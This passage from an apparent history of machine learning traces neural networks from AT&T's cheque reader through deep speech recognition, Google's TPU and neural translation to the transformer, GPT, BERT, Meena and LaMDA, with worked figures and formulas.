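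The pooling patent can't have expired in 2007 either. The patent office granted it in November 1991, on an application filed in November 1989. US patents from that period last 17 years from grant or 20 years from filing, whichever is longer, which gives an expiry date of November 2009.

LeCun gave the patents less weight in an earlier account. He wrote on his website in the early 2000s that the handwriting work "had reached a point of diminishing return", particularly once NCR had gone. He had just become a department head, and the web was new. He turned to DjVu, a format for putting scanned documents online. In the later interview he also mentions that interest in neural networks was dying. He may have had several sufficient reasons to stop, and the importance of the legal one may have been exaggerated in later retellings.

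The blogger reasonably objects that patents on a product belong with the company that sells it, and a licence for AT&T's researchers could have served both sides. The loss of contact between the groups was harder to repair. NCR kept the machines and customers but, if LeCun is right, had nobody who could develop the method further. Cohen and Levinthal's idea of absorptive capacity describes this problem.

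### Did the split delay deep learning?

Convolutional networks became the standard method in computer vision only after 2012, when a team from Toronto used one to win a photo-recognition contest by a wide margin. AT&T's lawyers may be to blame for much of the wait, but it could also be that computers were too slow and collections of labelled images too small.

A rough calculation supports the rival explanation. Training LeNet-5 with 20 passes through 60,000 digits takes about a trillion multiplications. The 2012 network had 60 million parameters, a thousand times as many as LeNet-5, and learned from 1.2 million labelled photographs. Training it took around 2 × 10^17 multiplications, nearly 200,000 times as many, which two graphics cards completed in under a week.

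Bell Labs had built special chips for running neural networks, including ANNA, which the group first tested in 1992. LeCun's *Image Processing Research Dept at AT&T Labs Research* gives ANNA's peak speed as 4 billion multiplications and additions per second. At that speed, the 2012 training run would have taken almost two years of continuous computation. ANNA also held only 4,096 weights, at a precision probably too low for training. A group with a roomful of computers might have managed the arithmetic by the mid-2000s, but ImageNet, the collection used for the contest, first appeared in 2009.

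The patents were also a weak barrier. Their only listed foreign counterparts are in Canada and Japan, so European laboratories were apparently free to use the method, but LeCun remembers only small projects there. Microsoft used convolutional networks for Chinese characters in the early 2000s, when both American patents were still in force or had only just lapsed. LeCun was publishing on face detection by 2004. Even before the split, he says, the method had spread within AT&T but "not very much outside", which he suggests was partly because laboratories had no common software and each wrote its own.

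The split could still have delayed some applications, because many useful tasks are much smaller than the 2012 contest. The cheque reader had shown in the 1990s that a modest network could be commercially useful, and if the same team had stayed together, it might have moved on to forms, faces or medical images several years sooner. It might also have collected larger sets of labelled images, in which case the lack of interest partly caused the shortage of data. But nobody at AT&T seems to have planned such a project.

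On this evidence, the split probably interrupted one strong group for about six years and explains little of the wait until 2012. Its effect on what other researchers knew is harder to judge. LeCun recalls that most of the younger vision researchers at a 2012 workshop in Florence on the contest did not know what a convolutional network was. If the Bell Labs team had kept building and publishing, it might have made these networks better known, but interest in neural networks had already declined more widely by about 1995, before the companies separated.

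## Neural networks enter speech recognition and translation, 2009 to 2016

Neural networks were out of fashion when AT&T split up its cheque-reading team in 1996. They returned to large firms' products first in speech recognition and then in translation. Microsoft and Google were using deep networks (those with many layers) to recognise speech within three years of the first strong results. Google began moving its translation service to a neural network two years after its researchers published the basic method.

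### What the acoustic model does

A speech recogniser of around 2010 first cut a recording into frames, about a hundred per second, and reduced each frame to a few dozen numbers describing the sound. An acoustic model then scored how well each frame matched each of several thousand speech sounds. These sounds were so finely divided that one might be just the middle part of the vowel in "cat", with a k before it and a t after it. The recogniser then found the most likely sentence by combining these scores with a hidden Markov model, which describes how sounds follow one another, and a language model, which gives probabilities for sequences of words.

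For decades the acoustic model was a Gaussian mixture model. This represents each speech sound as a set of bell-shaped distributions around typical examples, and a frame scores well if it falls near the centre of one. The method works best when the numbers it receives are roughly independent of each other. The numbers in neighbouring frames are correlated, so engineers gained little by feeding several frames to the model at once.

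A deep network could take in eleven frames together and give a probability for every speech sound. Hinton, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition*, attribute most of the improvement to this use of neighbouring frames and to the fine division of the sounds. The rest of the recogniser stayed as it was, apart from one conversion. The hidden Markov model needs the probability of the frame given the sound, while the network supplies the probability of the sound given the frame. Bayes's rule connects them:

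p(frame | sound) is proportional to p(sound | frame) ÷ p(sound)

Suppose the network gives a frame a 60 percent chance of being silence and a 30 percent chance of being a certain kind of "s", but silence makes up 30 percent of all recordings and that "s" only 1 percent. Engineers could correct for this by dividing each sound's chance by its share of the recordings, which gives scores of 2 for silence and 30 for "s". They also used the old recogniser to label the training data by matching each frame of a recording to a sound in the transcript.

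### From Toronto to three companies

Researchers had tried neural networks on speech in the late 1980s. *Speech Recognition and Deep Learning* (Vanhoucke, 2012) calls the period that followed a "20-year dry-spell". The early networks had a single layer between input and output, because the computers and training methods of the time could not handle more layers on large amounts of data. These networks did not beat mixture models by enough to replace them.

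In 2009 Abdel-rahman Mohamed, a graduate student at the University of Toronto, began applying deep networks to speech after hearing a lecture by Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist there. Ordinary computers were too slow, so he worked with George Dahl, another student, who had found an efficient way to train networks on the graphics processors (GPUs) made for computer games. Their networks beat earlier methods on a small standard test.

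Their presentation at a workshop that year got a mixed reaction, according to the University of Toronto's *Leading breakthroughs in speech recognition software at Microsoft, Google, IBM*. Some listeners doubted that the gains would carry over to realistic speech, which was reasonable because earlier improvements on that test often had not. Dahl later recalled "a lot of initial resistance from the speech community". The resistance seems to have caused little delay, since Microsoft invited both students as interns the next year.

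At Microsoft they applied the method to spoken queries for the Bing search engine. Dong Yu, a Microsoft researcher, presented the work at the company's Asian laboratory in October 2010, and Frank Seide of that laboratory joined him in scaling it up. Vanhoucke (2013) recalls in *Acoustic Modeling and Deep Learning* that another Toronto student, Navdeep Jaitly, took the method to Google as an intern in the summer of 2011. Mohamed also worked with IBM. All three companies had speech groups that could test the method on their own data, which gave them the absorptive capacity to use it.

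In 2012 the Toronto group and the three companies published their results together. The figures are word error rates, except those for Bing, which are the percentage of sentences with at least one mistake.

| Task | Company | Hours of speech used to train the network | Errors with mixture model | Errors with deep network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone conversations | Microsoft | 309 | 27.4% | 18.5% |
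| Bing voice search | Microsoft | 24 | 36.2% | 30.4% |
| Google Voice Input | Google | 5,870 | 16.0% | 12.3% |
| YouTube videos | Google | 1,400 | 52.3% | 47.6% |
| Broadcast news | IBM | 50 | 18.8% | 17.5% |

The network removed a third of the errors on telephone conversations but only 7 percent on IBM's news recordings. A mixture model matched it on the telephone task only after training on 2,000 hours of speech and making several passes over each recording. Advocates of the new method made these comparisons, but they tested it against their own companies' highly tuned systems, and it made fewer errors on all five tasks.

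### The first products

The network needed a lot of computation because it used nearly all its parameters on every frame. At first it took 1.6 seconds to process one second of speech, too slow to keep up with a live speaker. Engineers then rounded the parameters to 8-bit whole numbers, which a processor can multiply much faster. Hinton and colleagues report that this cut the time to 0.21 seconds with no loss of accuracy.

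Microsoft added a deep network for speech recognition to its Audio Video Indexing Service in 2012. In *Deep-Neural-Network Speech Recognition Debuts*, a post on the company's research site, Knies calls this the first commercial product to use one. The network made 10 to 20 percent fewer errors than the best mixture models and used about 30 percent less processing time. Unlike the older systems, it did not need to go over a recording several times to adjust to the speaker.

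Google followed in July 2012 with Android 4.1 (Jelly Bean), whose speech recogniser made over 20 percent fewer errors. It came out before the researchers were due to present their paper in September. The release came about a year after Jaitly's internship and less than three years after the Toronto results, but more than twenty years after the first neural networks for speech. Little of that longer delay seems due to corporate reluctance, since the early versions weren't good enough to be worth deploying.

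### A chip to make speech recognition affordable

Better speech recognition could create more demand than Google's computers could handle. Its engineers had discussed special chips since 2006, but had concluded that the few programs able to use them could run almost for free on spare capacity. According to Jouppi, Young and colleagues (2017), in *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*, this changed in 2013, when a projection showed that Google would have to double its data centres if people used voice search for three minutes a day. Jeff Dean, a senior engineer who had helped build up Google Brain, the company's deep-learning group, put the case to executives in two slides, according to The New York Times' *The Great A.I. Awakening* (2016).

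Google designed, built and installed the chip in 15 months and had it in use in 2015. The tensor processing unit (TPU) was for running finished networks, and Google bought GPUs to train them. At its centre is a grid of 256 by 256 units, each of which multiplies two 8-bit numbers and adds the result to a running total. The chip does this 700 million times a second:

65,536 units × 2 operations × 700 million ≈ 92 trillion operations per second

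Numbers pass from one unit to the next across the grid, so the chip reads from memory less often and uses less energy.

Jouppi and colleagues measured the TPU at 15 to 30 times the speed of the Intel processors and Nvidia GPUs in the same data centres. Its performance per watt was 30 to 80 times as high excluding the host server's power, and 14 to 34 times as high including it.

The results behind these averages varied widely. On one image network, the TPU was 71 times as fast as the Intel processor. On two recurrent networks, the type that Google used for translation, it was only 3.5 and 1.2 times as fast, mainly because it spent much of its time waiting for parameters to arrive from memory. The tests also set strict limits on response time, and on one network a limit of about seven milliseconds held the GPU to 37 percent of its full output. Such limits suit a company answering live requests,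 but they understate how well the GPU would perform on work that can wait.

Special-purpose hardware is usually a poor investment because it speeds up only one task. Dean argued that many products could use neural networks, so one chip would serve them all. By July 2016 Google was also running search ranking, translation and image recognition on TPUs. Google could recover the cost through its own services without selling the chips.

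### Neural translation

Google Translate had used phrase-based translation since its launch in 2006. It broke a sentence into words and short phrases, looked up likely translations in tables compiled from existing translations, and assembled the pieces. It translated each piece largely without regard to the others.

Three Google researchers, Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014), in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, replaced all of this with a pair of recurrent networks, which process text one word at a time and update a stored list of numbers as they go. The first network reads the source sentence and ends with 8,000 numbers that represent it. The second starts from those numbers and produces the translation word by word:

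p(translation) = p(word 1 | source) × p(word 2 | source, word 1) × p(word 3 | source, words 1 and 2) × …

The researchers scored their translations with BLEU, a measure from 0 to 100 of how closely a translation's wording matches human translations. Five of their models combined scored 34.8 from English to French, against 33.3 for a phrase-based system and 37.0 for the best system then available. Feeding in the source sentence backwards raised a single model's score from 25.9 to 30.6. They suspected that this made training easier by bringing the first words of the source sentence and its translation closer together.

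Accounts differ on how well the method handled long sentences. Sutskever and colleagues reported no difficulty with them, whereas The New York Times puts the limit at about seven words. Schuster (2017), in *Moving to Neural Machine Translation at Google*, also lists long sentences as its main weakness, since the stored numbers had to carry everything. Researchers in Montreal offered a remedy in the same month, called attention, which lets the second network look back at every word of the source. (The transformer, which also came out of translation work, relies on attention throughout.)

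By 2015 Google faced competition in machine translation. University systems matched its translations at an annual workshop that year, the researcher Kyunghyun Cho told Communications of the ACM, and the Chinese search company Baidu published its own work on neural translation. In September Google Brain began rebuilding the method to run on the company's standard software. Mike Schuster led the project, with two other engineers.

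Macduff Hughes, the director of Google Translate, heard about their plans in February 2016 and guessed that a launch might take three years. A month later the two teams compared their systems on English to French. The neural system gained seven BLEU points, and Translate's engineers considered a gain of one very good. Human raters, scoring sentences from 0 to 6, rated it 0.4 higher on average, about as much as the old system had improved since it began. In mid-March Hughes suspended all work on the old system.

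The project grew from three people to more than thirty by April, and its request for 2,000 more GPUs took ten days to fill. Speed was the main obstacle, since a ten-word sentence had taken ten seconds to translate in February. The Translate team added delays for a small share of users, who noticed an eightfold slowdown but not a fivefold one. By May the engineers had concluded that they could not launch without TPUs.

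Schuster reports that the time to translate a sentence fell from 10 seconds to 0.2 in two months. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) describes a test in which the TPU was 3.4 times as fast as a machine with two Intel processors and about 8 times as fast as a GPU. Much of the fiftyfold improvement must therefore have come from software.

On 27 September 2016 Google moved all its Chinese-to-English translation to the new system. *A Neural Network for Machine Translation, at Production Scale* (Le and Schuster, 2016) reports about 18 million of these translations a day. Eight languages followed in November, and the total reached 97 by August 2017. The first launch came about seven months after Hughes estimated that the work would take three years.

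Google announced that the new system made about 60 percent fewer errors. The figure was based on raters' scores rather than a count of errors, and it measured how much of the gap between the old system and human translators the new system closed. From Chinese to English, raters gave the old system 3.69, the new one 4.26 and human translators 4.64, so the new system closed about 60 percent of the gap. Across six language pairs, the share ranged from 58 to 87 percent. The test used single sentences from Wikipedia and news sites, which are easier to translate than whole documents, but the improvement was still far larger than Google Translate's usual progress.

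### Replacing a component and launching a product

Neural networks replaced one stage of an existing speech recognition program and nearly all of the translation engine. The translation website, app and users stayed the same, and Hughes even hoped to make the switch without telling anyone. Neither project needed a new market. Schuster's team could win over a sceptical manager with a month of testing against the existing system, but supporters of a new kind of product can't do this because there is no earlier version to beat.

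Agreed measures of translation quality also helped the engineers decide what to leave out. Wu and colleagues found that an extra stage of training raised BLEU by almost a point on one test, but human raters saw no improvement, so the researchers left it out of their tests on Google's own data. Hughes had the authority to stop the old projects and move people to the new one.

Users also already expected mistakes from speech recognition and machine translation, so Google could launch an imperfect system as long as it was better than the last one. Its old speech recogniser got about one word in six wrong, and the new one about one in eight. The neural translator sometimes dropped words, and it once translated a dog walker as a dog sled.

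The replacement effect hardly applied either, since Translate earned very little money and easier voice search probably meant more searches. But the favourable conditions occurred together, so these examples cannot show which mattered most.

Google's voicemail transcription also had an acoustic model to replace, a measurable error rate and users accustomed to mistakes, yet it kept its mixture models until 2015, three years after Android had dropped them. This suggests that those conditions were not always enough for quick adoption. *The neural networks behind Google Voice transcription* (Beaufays, 2015) describes a rebuild from scratch that roughly halved the errors. The old transcripts contained too many mistakes to train on, so Google asked users to donate their voicemails and transcribed them repeatedly with gradually improving models. Neural networks were available inside the company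 throughout, but someone still had to do this work for a less prominent service.

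## The transformer inside and outside Google, 2017 to 2019

Google's 2016 translation system relied on recurrent networks and used attention to give them access to the source sentence. By June 2017 eight researchers working at Google had built a translation network called the transformer, which kept attention but dropped recurrence. Google then used it mostly to interpret text, including search queries, while OpenAI trained it to predict text. Much of the later argument over whether Google neglected its own invention comes from that difference.

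### How attention works

A transformer splits text into tokens and replaces each one with a vector, a list of numbers that training adjusts. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, used 512 numbers per token. They added a second list encoding the token's position, because attention alone ignores word order and would treat "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" alike.

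The network then has to add information from the other tokens to each token's vector. "Bank", for example, means one thing after "river" and another after "savings". The network multiplies each vector by learned parameters to produce three more lists of numbers, called the query, the key and the value. Loosely, the query describes what information is relevant to the token, the key describes what information the token contains, and the value is that information. Training sets the parameters, so nobody assigns the lists a meaning in advance.

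To update a token, the network compares its query with the key of every token, including its own. It multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, which gives a high score where they match. It divides each score by √d, where d is the length of a query. A function called softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. The result for the token is the average of all the values, using those weights. For all tokens at once, the formula is:

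Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V are tables holding the queries, keys and values, with one row per token, and QKᵀ holds the scores for every pair of tokens.

Take the phrase "river bank", with invented numbers and d = 4. The query for "bank" is (1, 1, 1, 1).

| Token | Key | Score | Score ÷ √4 | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| river | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 0.73 | (10, 0) |
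| bank | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.27 | (0, 10) |

The result for "bank" is 0.73 × (10, 0) + 0.27 × (0, 10) = (7.3, 2.7), so most of it now comes from "river". Without the division by √4, "river" would have had a weight of 0.88. Real queries have many more dimensions and give larger scores. Without the division, softmax would put nearly all the weight on one token, which makes training difficult.

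The original model ran eight attention calculations, called heads, in parallel in each layer, each with its own parameters. Some heads appeared to learn recognisable tasks, such as linking "its" to the noun it stands for. Using a single head lowered the translation score by 0.9 points. After the attention step, a small ordinary neural network processed each token separately. An encoder made of six such layers processed the source sentence, and a decoder made of another six produced the translation.

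### Why it trains in parallel

A recurrent network processes text one token at a time, updating a set of stored numbers called its state. As the textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, it needs each state to compute the next, so a longer text requires more sequential steps, and adding processors does not reduce their number. A transformer layer does not have this dependency, so a GPU can compute the attention scores for every pair of tokens at the same time.

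Although the decoder produces a translation one word after another, it doesn't need a chain during training either, because the correct translation is already known. The network can predict the second word from the correct first word, the third from the correct first two, and so on, all at once. To stop it from copying the answer, a step called masking sets the scores for later tokens to minus infinity, which gives them a weight of zero.

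Attention handles tokens in parallel, but it compares every token with every other. For n tokens, each a vector of length d, the work grows as n² × d in an attention layer and as n × d² in a recurrent layer. For a sentence of 50 tokens with vectors of 512 numbers, that is about 1.3 million for attention and 13 million for recurrence. The two are equal at 512 tokens, and at 5,000 tokens attention needs about ten times as much work. The extra work on long texts hardly mattered at first, because translation mostly involves single sentences.

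Parallel training also does not make a trained model generate text any faster. The model has no correct answer to work from, so it must still produce each token before starting the next. Vaswani and colleagues listed making generation less sequential among their research goals.

### The 2017 results

They trained a smaller transformer in 12 hours and a larger one in three and a half days, each on a single machine with eight GPUs. The table compares these models with the recurrent system behind Google Translate and a convolutional system from Facebook. "Combined" means that several trained models worked together. The table gives quality in BLEU points, as before, and the estimated number of operations used in training.

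| System | English to German | Training cost | English to French | Training cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google recurrent, single | 24.6 | 2.3 × 10^19 | 39.9 | 1.4 × 10^20 |
| Google recurrent, combined | 26.3 | 1.8 × 10^20 | 41.2 | 1.1 × 10^21 |
| Facebook convolutional, combined | 26.4 | 7.7 × 10^19 | 41.3 | 1.2 × 10^21 |
| Smaller transformer | 27.3 | 3.3 × 10^18 | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10^18 |
| Larger transformer | 28.4 | 2.3 × 10^19 | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10^19 |

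The German result is more impressive. Even the smaller transformer beat every earlier system, with less than a twentieth of the training computation of the combined ones. The larger model used about as much computation as Google's single recurrent model and scored nearly four points higher. In French, the larger model beat the combined systems by only half a point, though it used about a fiftieth of the computation. The paper's text also gives the model's French score as 41.0 in one place, which would put it slightly behind them. The computation figures are rough, since the researchers multiplied training time by the number of GPUs and an assumed speed for each.

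The transformer also did well at working out the grammatical structure of English sentences, with little adjustment for the task. This was an early sign that it would be useful beyond translation. The researchers published their code, so any laboratory with a few GPUs could try it.

### GPT and the next word

Translation systems learn from sentences that people have translated. Far more text exists without a translation or any other label, and in 2018 OpenAI and Google each published a way to train transformers on it.

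OpenAI's came first, in June. Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, trained a 12-layer transformer to predict the next token in more than 7,000 unpublished books. Training adjusted the parameters to make this sum as high as possible:

log P(token 1) + log P(token 2 | token 1) + log P(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) + …

The sum is higher when the model gives more probability to the tokens that actually came next. The researchers then trained the model a little further on labelled examples of each task, such as judging whether two questions mean the same thing. The model, which became known as GPT, beat the best earlier results on 9 of 12 tasks.

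Much of GPT came from Google. It used Google's transformer, and its general method of training first on plain text and then on labelled examples built on a 2015 paper by two Google researchers, which OpenAI credited in its announcement. Ilya Sutskever, one of GPT's inventors, had worked on neural translation at Google but left before the transformer existed.

Google had even published the decoder-only design five months before OpenAI did. In January 2018, Liu, Saleh and colleagues (2018) at Google Brain described it in *Generating Wikipedia by Summarizing Long Sequences*. They removed the transformer's encoder and trained the decoder alone to predict the next word. They then gave it passages from web pages, including Google search results, and had it write the opening section of a Wikipedia article on the subject. Their best version scored 38.8 on a measure of overlap with the real article,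 compared with 12.7 for a recurrent network. AI summaries in search engines do roughly the same task today. But Google's model was built for one kind of summary, whereas OpenAI trained a general model first and then adapted it to many tasks.

### BERT and the missing word

Google's best-known language model of 2018 was BERT. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) hid some of the words in a text and trained a transformer to fill them in using the words on both sides. GPT could use only the words before a gap. In "the traveller needs a ___ to enter the country", the words after the gap are as useful as the words before it.

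The program picked 15 percent of the tokens for the model to predict. It replaced most of them with a marker and some with a random token, and left the rest unchanged. This mixture was meant to keep the model from depending on a marker that would never appear in real use. The training text was English Wikipedia and a collection of books, about 3.3 billion words.

The smaller BERT was the same size as GPT, with 110 million parameters, and had almost the same design apart from the masking. The larger BERT had 340 million. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, the larger BERT scored 80.5 and GPT scored 72.8, but BERT was bigger and had more text to learn from. Devlin and colleagues also made a fairer comparison by training two models of the same size on the same text, one to fill in missing words and the other to predict the next word. The missing-word model scored 87.9 at finding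 the answer to a question in a passage, while the next-word model scored 77.8. The missing-word model led by only about two points at judging whether one sentence follows from another.

The 2018 results suggested that filling gaps was the better choice for a company that wanted models that understood text. OpenAI had no other obvious goal, since the GPT paper has "understanding" in its title and none of its 12 tasks involved writing.

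### Why predicting the next word led to writing

A model trained to predict the next token can write without any change to its design, because extending a text one token at a time is close to what it did in training, when it saw only the earlier words. BERT learned to fill gaps using the words on both sides, but a sentence that is still being written has no words to the right of the gap. A program can put a gap at the end of a text and have BERT fill it, but BERT had little training on such gaps, and the results tend to be poor.

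The second advantage took longer to become clear. BERT needed labelled examples and a separately adjusted copy for each task. With a next-word model, a person can often write the task out as text and let the model continue. OpenAI tried a simple version of this with film reviews, adding the word "very" to the end of each review and checking whether the model gave "positive" or "negative" a higher probability of coming next. This method classified about 80 percent of reviews correctly, with no training on labelled reviews. The untuned model did worse on other tasks, and a very simple program beat it at answering questions. But its scores rose steadily during training, which suggested that a better next-word model would also be better at tasks nobody had trained it for.

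That gave OpenAI a reason to make the model larger. Training GPT had taken a month on eight GPUs, which was a lot for a language experiment at the time, but any large firm could easily have supplied more. OpenAI noted in its announcement that the training text was only a few thousand books and that there was "significant room for improvement" with more computing power and data. The next model, GPT-2, was trained on 40 gigabytes of internet text and could write coherent paragraphs, according to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019).

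### BERT in Google Search

Google announced on 25 October 2019 that it was using BERT in Search, a year after the BERT paper and 28 months after the transformer paper. Google reported in *Understanding searches better than ever before* that BERT affected one in ten English searches in the United States. BERT helped rank results and choose featured snippets, the short extracts that sometimes appear above the results. Google was using it for snippets in about two dozen countries.

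One of Google's examples is the query "2019 brazil traveler to usa need a visa". The older system gave too little weight to "to" and returned pages for Americans visiting Brazil. With BERT, Search returned a page for Brazilians visiting the United States. BERT still made mistakes, and its best answer for "what state is south of Nebraska" was a community called South Nebraska.

Some BERT models were too demanding for Google's usual hardware, so the company began using its latest Cloud TPUs to serve search results. Running these models was still easier than generating answers would have been, because BERT can process a query and a passage together in one pass, whereas a model that writes a 200-token answer has to run 200 times in sequence.

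Pandu Nayak, the vice president in charge of Search, called BERT the most positive change in five years, as Abril (2019) reported in *Google Says Its Latest Tech Tweak Provides Better Search Results. Here’s How*. Google did not publish a figure for how much results improved. BERT affected one in ten searches, and for some of them the difference may have been small.

### Did Google neglect its invention?

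Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, thinks the usual story is "a bit misunderstood". On the podcast Cheeky Pint in April 2026, he said that the transformer came out of an effort to improve translation and that Google used it in Search immediately. He credited BERT and MUM, a later transformer model, with some of the biggest jumps in search quality in that period. He had made much the same argument on another podcast in May 2025, according to a transcript published by The Singju Post.

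Google co-founder Sergey Brin was much more critical when he spoke at Stanford in December 2025. According to the transcript in Stanford eCorner's *Google Origins and AI Futures* (2025), he said Google "messed up" by underinvesting when it published the transformer paper. He said the company did not take the work seriously enough or put enough into scaling up computing power. It was also too scared to release a chatbot to the public because chatbots "say dumb things", he said, and OpenAI "ran with it".

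The two accounts are compatible because Pichai is mostly talking about the transformer's role in Search, while Brin is mostly talking about larger models and chatbots. Each also concedes much of the other's point. Brin said neural networks were already doing some of the work in Search and that the transformer let them do more. Pichai acknowledged that Google had an internal chatbot and was not the first to release one.

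The replacement effect would predict this split between the two uses. BERT, like the neural translator, improved an existing product, whereas a system that wrote its own answers might have competed with the results pages where Google sold advertising. The risks also differed, because a user whose query BERT misreads sees a less useful list of links, while a chatbot's mistake is a false statement from Google itself. None of this shows which consideration mattered most to the people deciding.

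The public record does not support Pichai's "immediately". Google announced BERT in Search more than two years after the transformer was published, though it may have used transformers there earlier. Google Translate, the product that prompted the research, took even longer, about three years. Google Research's *Recent Advances in Google Translate*, which Synced (2020) covered that June, describes replacing the 2016 system with one that used a transformer encoder but a recurrent decoder.

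Google had technical reasons to wait. In *The Best of Both Worlds* (2018), Google researchers, including several of the transformer's inventors, improved the older recurrent design until it beat the original transformer at translation, and combinations of the two did better still. A recurrent decoder also loses little speed in use, since both kinds of decoder produce one word at a time. Translate already had a good system, and for a while the transformer was not clearly better.

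Brin's criticism is more believable because it is an admission, but he gave no figures, and it fits the years after 2018 better than 2018. Google was not yet behind in scale that year, since the larger BERT had three times as many parameters as GPT and was trained on several times as much text. As Brin pointed out, Google also had its own chips and some of the world's largest data centres, but it had not decided to use them for training much larger models. The gap in scale became obvious in 2020 with OpenAI's GPT-3, which had about 500 times as many parameters as the larger BERT.

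## Google's unreleased chatbots, 2018 to 2022

While Google was bringing BERT into Search, another group of its researchers was training transformers to hold conversations. They described their first chatbot, Meena, in January 2020, and Google showed its successor, LaMDA, at its annual conference in May 2021. Members of the team asked Google several times to let outsiders use these systems. By the time OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google had agreed only to a restricted trial of LaMDA.

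Most of the account of events inside Google comes from a Wall Street Journal report of March 2023, which Fox Business republished as *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*. Its sources are current and former employees, many of them unnamed, who spoke after ChatGPT had made Google's caution look like a mistake. Google's own papers and blog posts from 2020 to early 2022 were written without that hindsight, but the company chose what to put in them.

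### Meena

Google's chatbot Meena began around 2018 as a side project of Daniel De Freitas, an engineer at YouTube. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) describes Meena as a transformer with 2.6 billion parameters, trained on 40 billion words of public social-media conversations. The model learned to predict each message in a thread from up to seven messages before it.

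Google trained Meena for 30 days on 2,048 TPU cores, going through the text 164 times, or about 10 trillion tokens in total. Although Meena was a small model, its training took roughly 1.6 × 10^23 operations by the usual rule of thumb, about half of what GPT-3 used later that year.

To reply, the program drew 20 candidate replies at random according to the model's probabilities and kept the most probable one. A more thorough search for the most probable reply gave dull results. When the researchers asked the program why it liked the ocean, most of the top answers from that search were versions of "I don't like the ocean, I love it."

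The researchers also needed a way to score conversation. Paid raters judged whether each reply made sense and, if it did, whether it was specific to what came before. If someone writes "I love tennis", the reply "That's nice" makes sense but is not specific, because it would fit dozens of other remarks. The overall score was the average of the two percentages, which penalised evasive chatbots. A trivial program that replied only "I don't know" or "ok" made sense 70 percent of the time but was never specific, so it scored 35.

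In free conversations of at least 14 turns, people scored 86 percent and Meena 79. The best rivals, Mitsuku and Cleverbot, scored 56 each, Microsoft's DialoGPT 48 and the Chinese chatbot XiaoIce 31. Adiwardana and colleagues concede that the comparison was somewhat unfair to XiaoIce, because its makers had designed it to keep users coming back and the test ignored qualities such as empathy. Raters were told to mark false statements as not making sense, but the conversations were mostly small talk, which contains few facts to check.

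The more important result concerned perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = e^(−average log probability of the correct tokens)

A model that gives every correct token a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10, and lower perplexity is better. The best version of Meena reached 10.2. The researchers compared only eight versions, but differences in perplexity accounted for 93 percent of the variation in the human scores. This suggested that a better next-word predictor would also be better at conversation. OpenAI was relying on much the same idea with GPT.

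### What LaMDA added

Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, joined the project, and the team renamed it LaMDA, for Language Model for Dialogue Applications. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) report in *LaMDA* that the largest version had 137 billion parameters, about 50 times as many as Meena. They trained it on a collection of 1.56 trillion words, with half of the data from public forums and the rest from Wikipedia, other web pages and programming sites. Training took 3.55 × 10^23 operations, slightly more than for GPT-3, OpenAI's best-known model, so Google had a chatbot of similar scale by January 2022 at the latest.

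LaMDA also learned from human judgements, a step known as fine-tuning. Raters chatted with the model, and other raters labelled its replies. The labels covered 6,400 conversations for quality and 8,000 for safety, including some in which people deliberately tried to provoke harmful answers. The researchers then trained LaMDA to predict these labels, so that one network could both write replies and grade them. At each turn it produced several candidates. The program discarded any with a predicted safety below a set threshold and ranked the others by this score:

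score = 3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

Suppose a bland reply has probabilities of 0.95, 0.10 and 0.05, and a livelier one has 0.85, 0.70 and 0.30. The bland reply scores 3.00 and the livelier one 3.55, so the program sends the livelier one even though it is slightly less likely to make sense.

Further training taught LaMDA to look up facts by imitating raters, who had used a search system, a calculator and a translator to correct unsupported claims. The model drafted a reply, sent a query to these tools, and then either sent another query or revised the draft. In one example, the draft claimed that the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne had inspired the painter Joan Miró, though his career was largely over before her first solo exhibition. Two searches found no support for the claim, and the final reply instead mentioned her practice of Japanese flower arranging, with a link.

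The table gives the results for the largest model. The last column is the share of replies making factual claims that raters could trace to a known source.

| Version | Sensible | Specific | Interesting | Safe | Claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 80.2% | 49.8% | 15.8% | 88.0% | 57.9% |
| After quality and safety training | 92.8% | 77.1% | 23.2% | 94.6% | 67.9% |
| With fact look-up as well | 92.3% | 79.0% | 25.7% | 95.2% | 73.2% |

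Raters also wrote their own replies for comparison. LaMDA's replies scored nearly as well as theirs on several measures and better on interestingness. They scored worse on safety, and on factual support when the raters could use search. Thoppilan and colleagues warn that the raters' replies may be a weak baseline, since the raters had little training and no incentive to write well.

The safety test used conversations meant to provoke the model, so the model's failure rate of about 5 percent probably overstates what ordinary users would have seen. But a popular product would have attracted people who wanted to provoke it. More than a quarter of the replies with factual claims had no traceable support, which is a serious weakness for a company people rely on to look things up.

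Making the model larger improved its safety much less than fine-tuning it on labelled examples did. Before fine-tuning, the version with 2 billion parameters scored 84.8 percent on safety and the version with 137 billion scored 88.0 percent. Fine-tuning raised the smaller version's score to 93.8 percent, though the labelled examples amounted to less than 0.001 percent of the training text. Google could therefore have kept improving safety without waiting for larger models, although good labels were slow and expensive to collect.

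### The requests for release

The table lists the proposals that former employees and Google have described. The first two may be the same request, since Fox Business gives few exact dates.

| When | Proposal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| About 2020 | A limited release of Meena, similar to OpenAI's first release of GPT-2 | Google's leadership refused, citing safety and fairness |
| About 2020 | Access for outside researchers | Executives refused |
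| From 2020 | Use in Google Assistant, the company's voice assistant | The Assistant team ran experiments with LaMDA, but Google did not release the result |
| By 2021 | A demonstration that the public could try | Executives refused |
| May 2022 | A release of LaMDA at the annual conference | Google decided against it, according to the former engineer Blake Lemoine |
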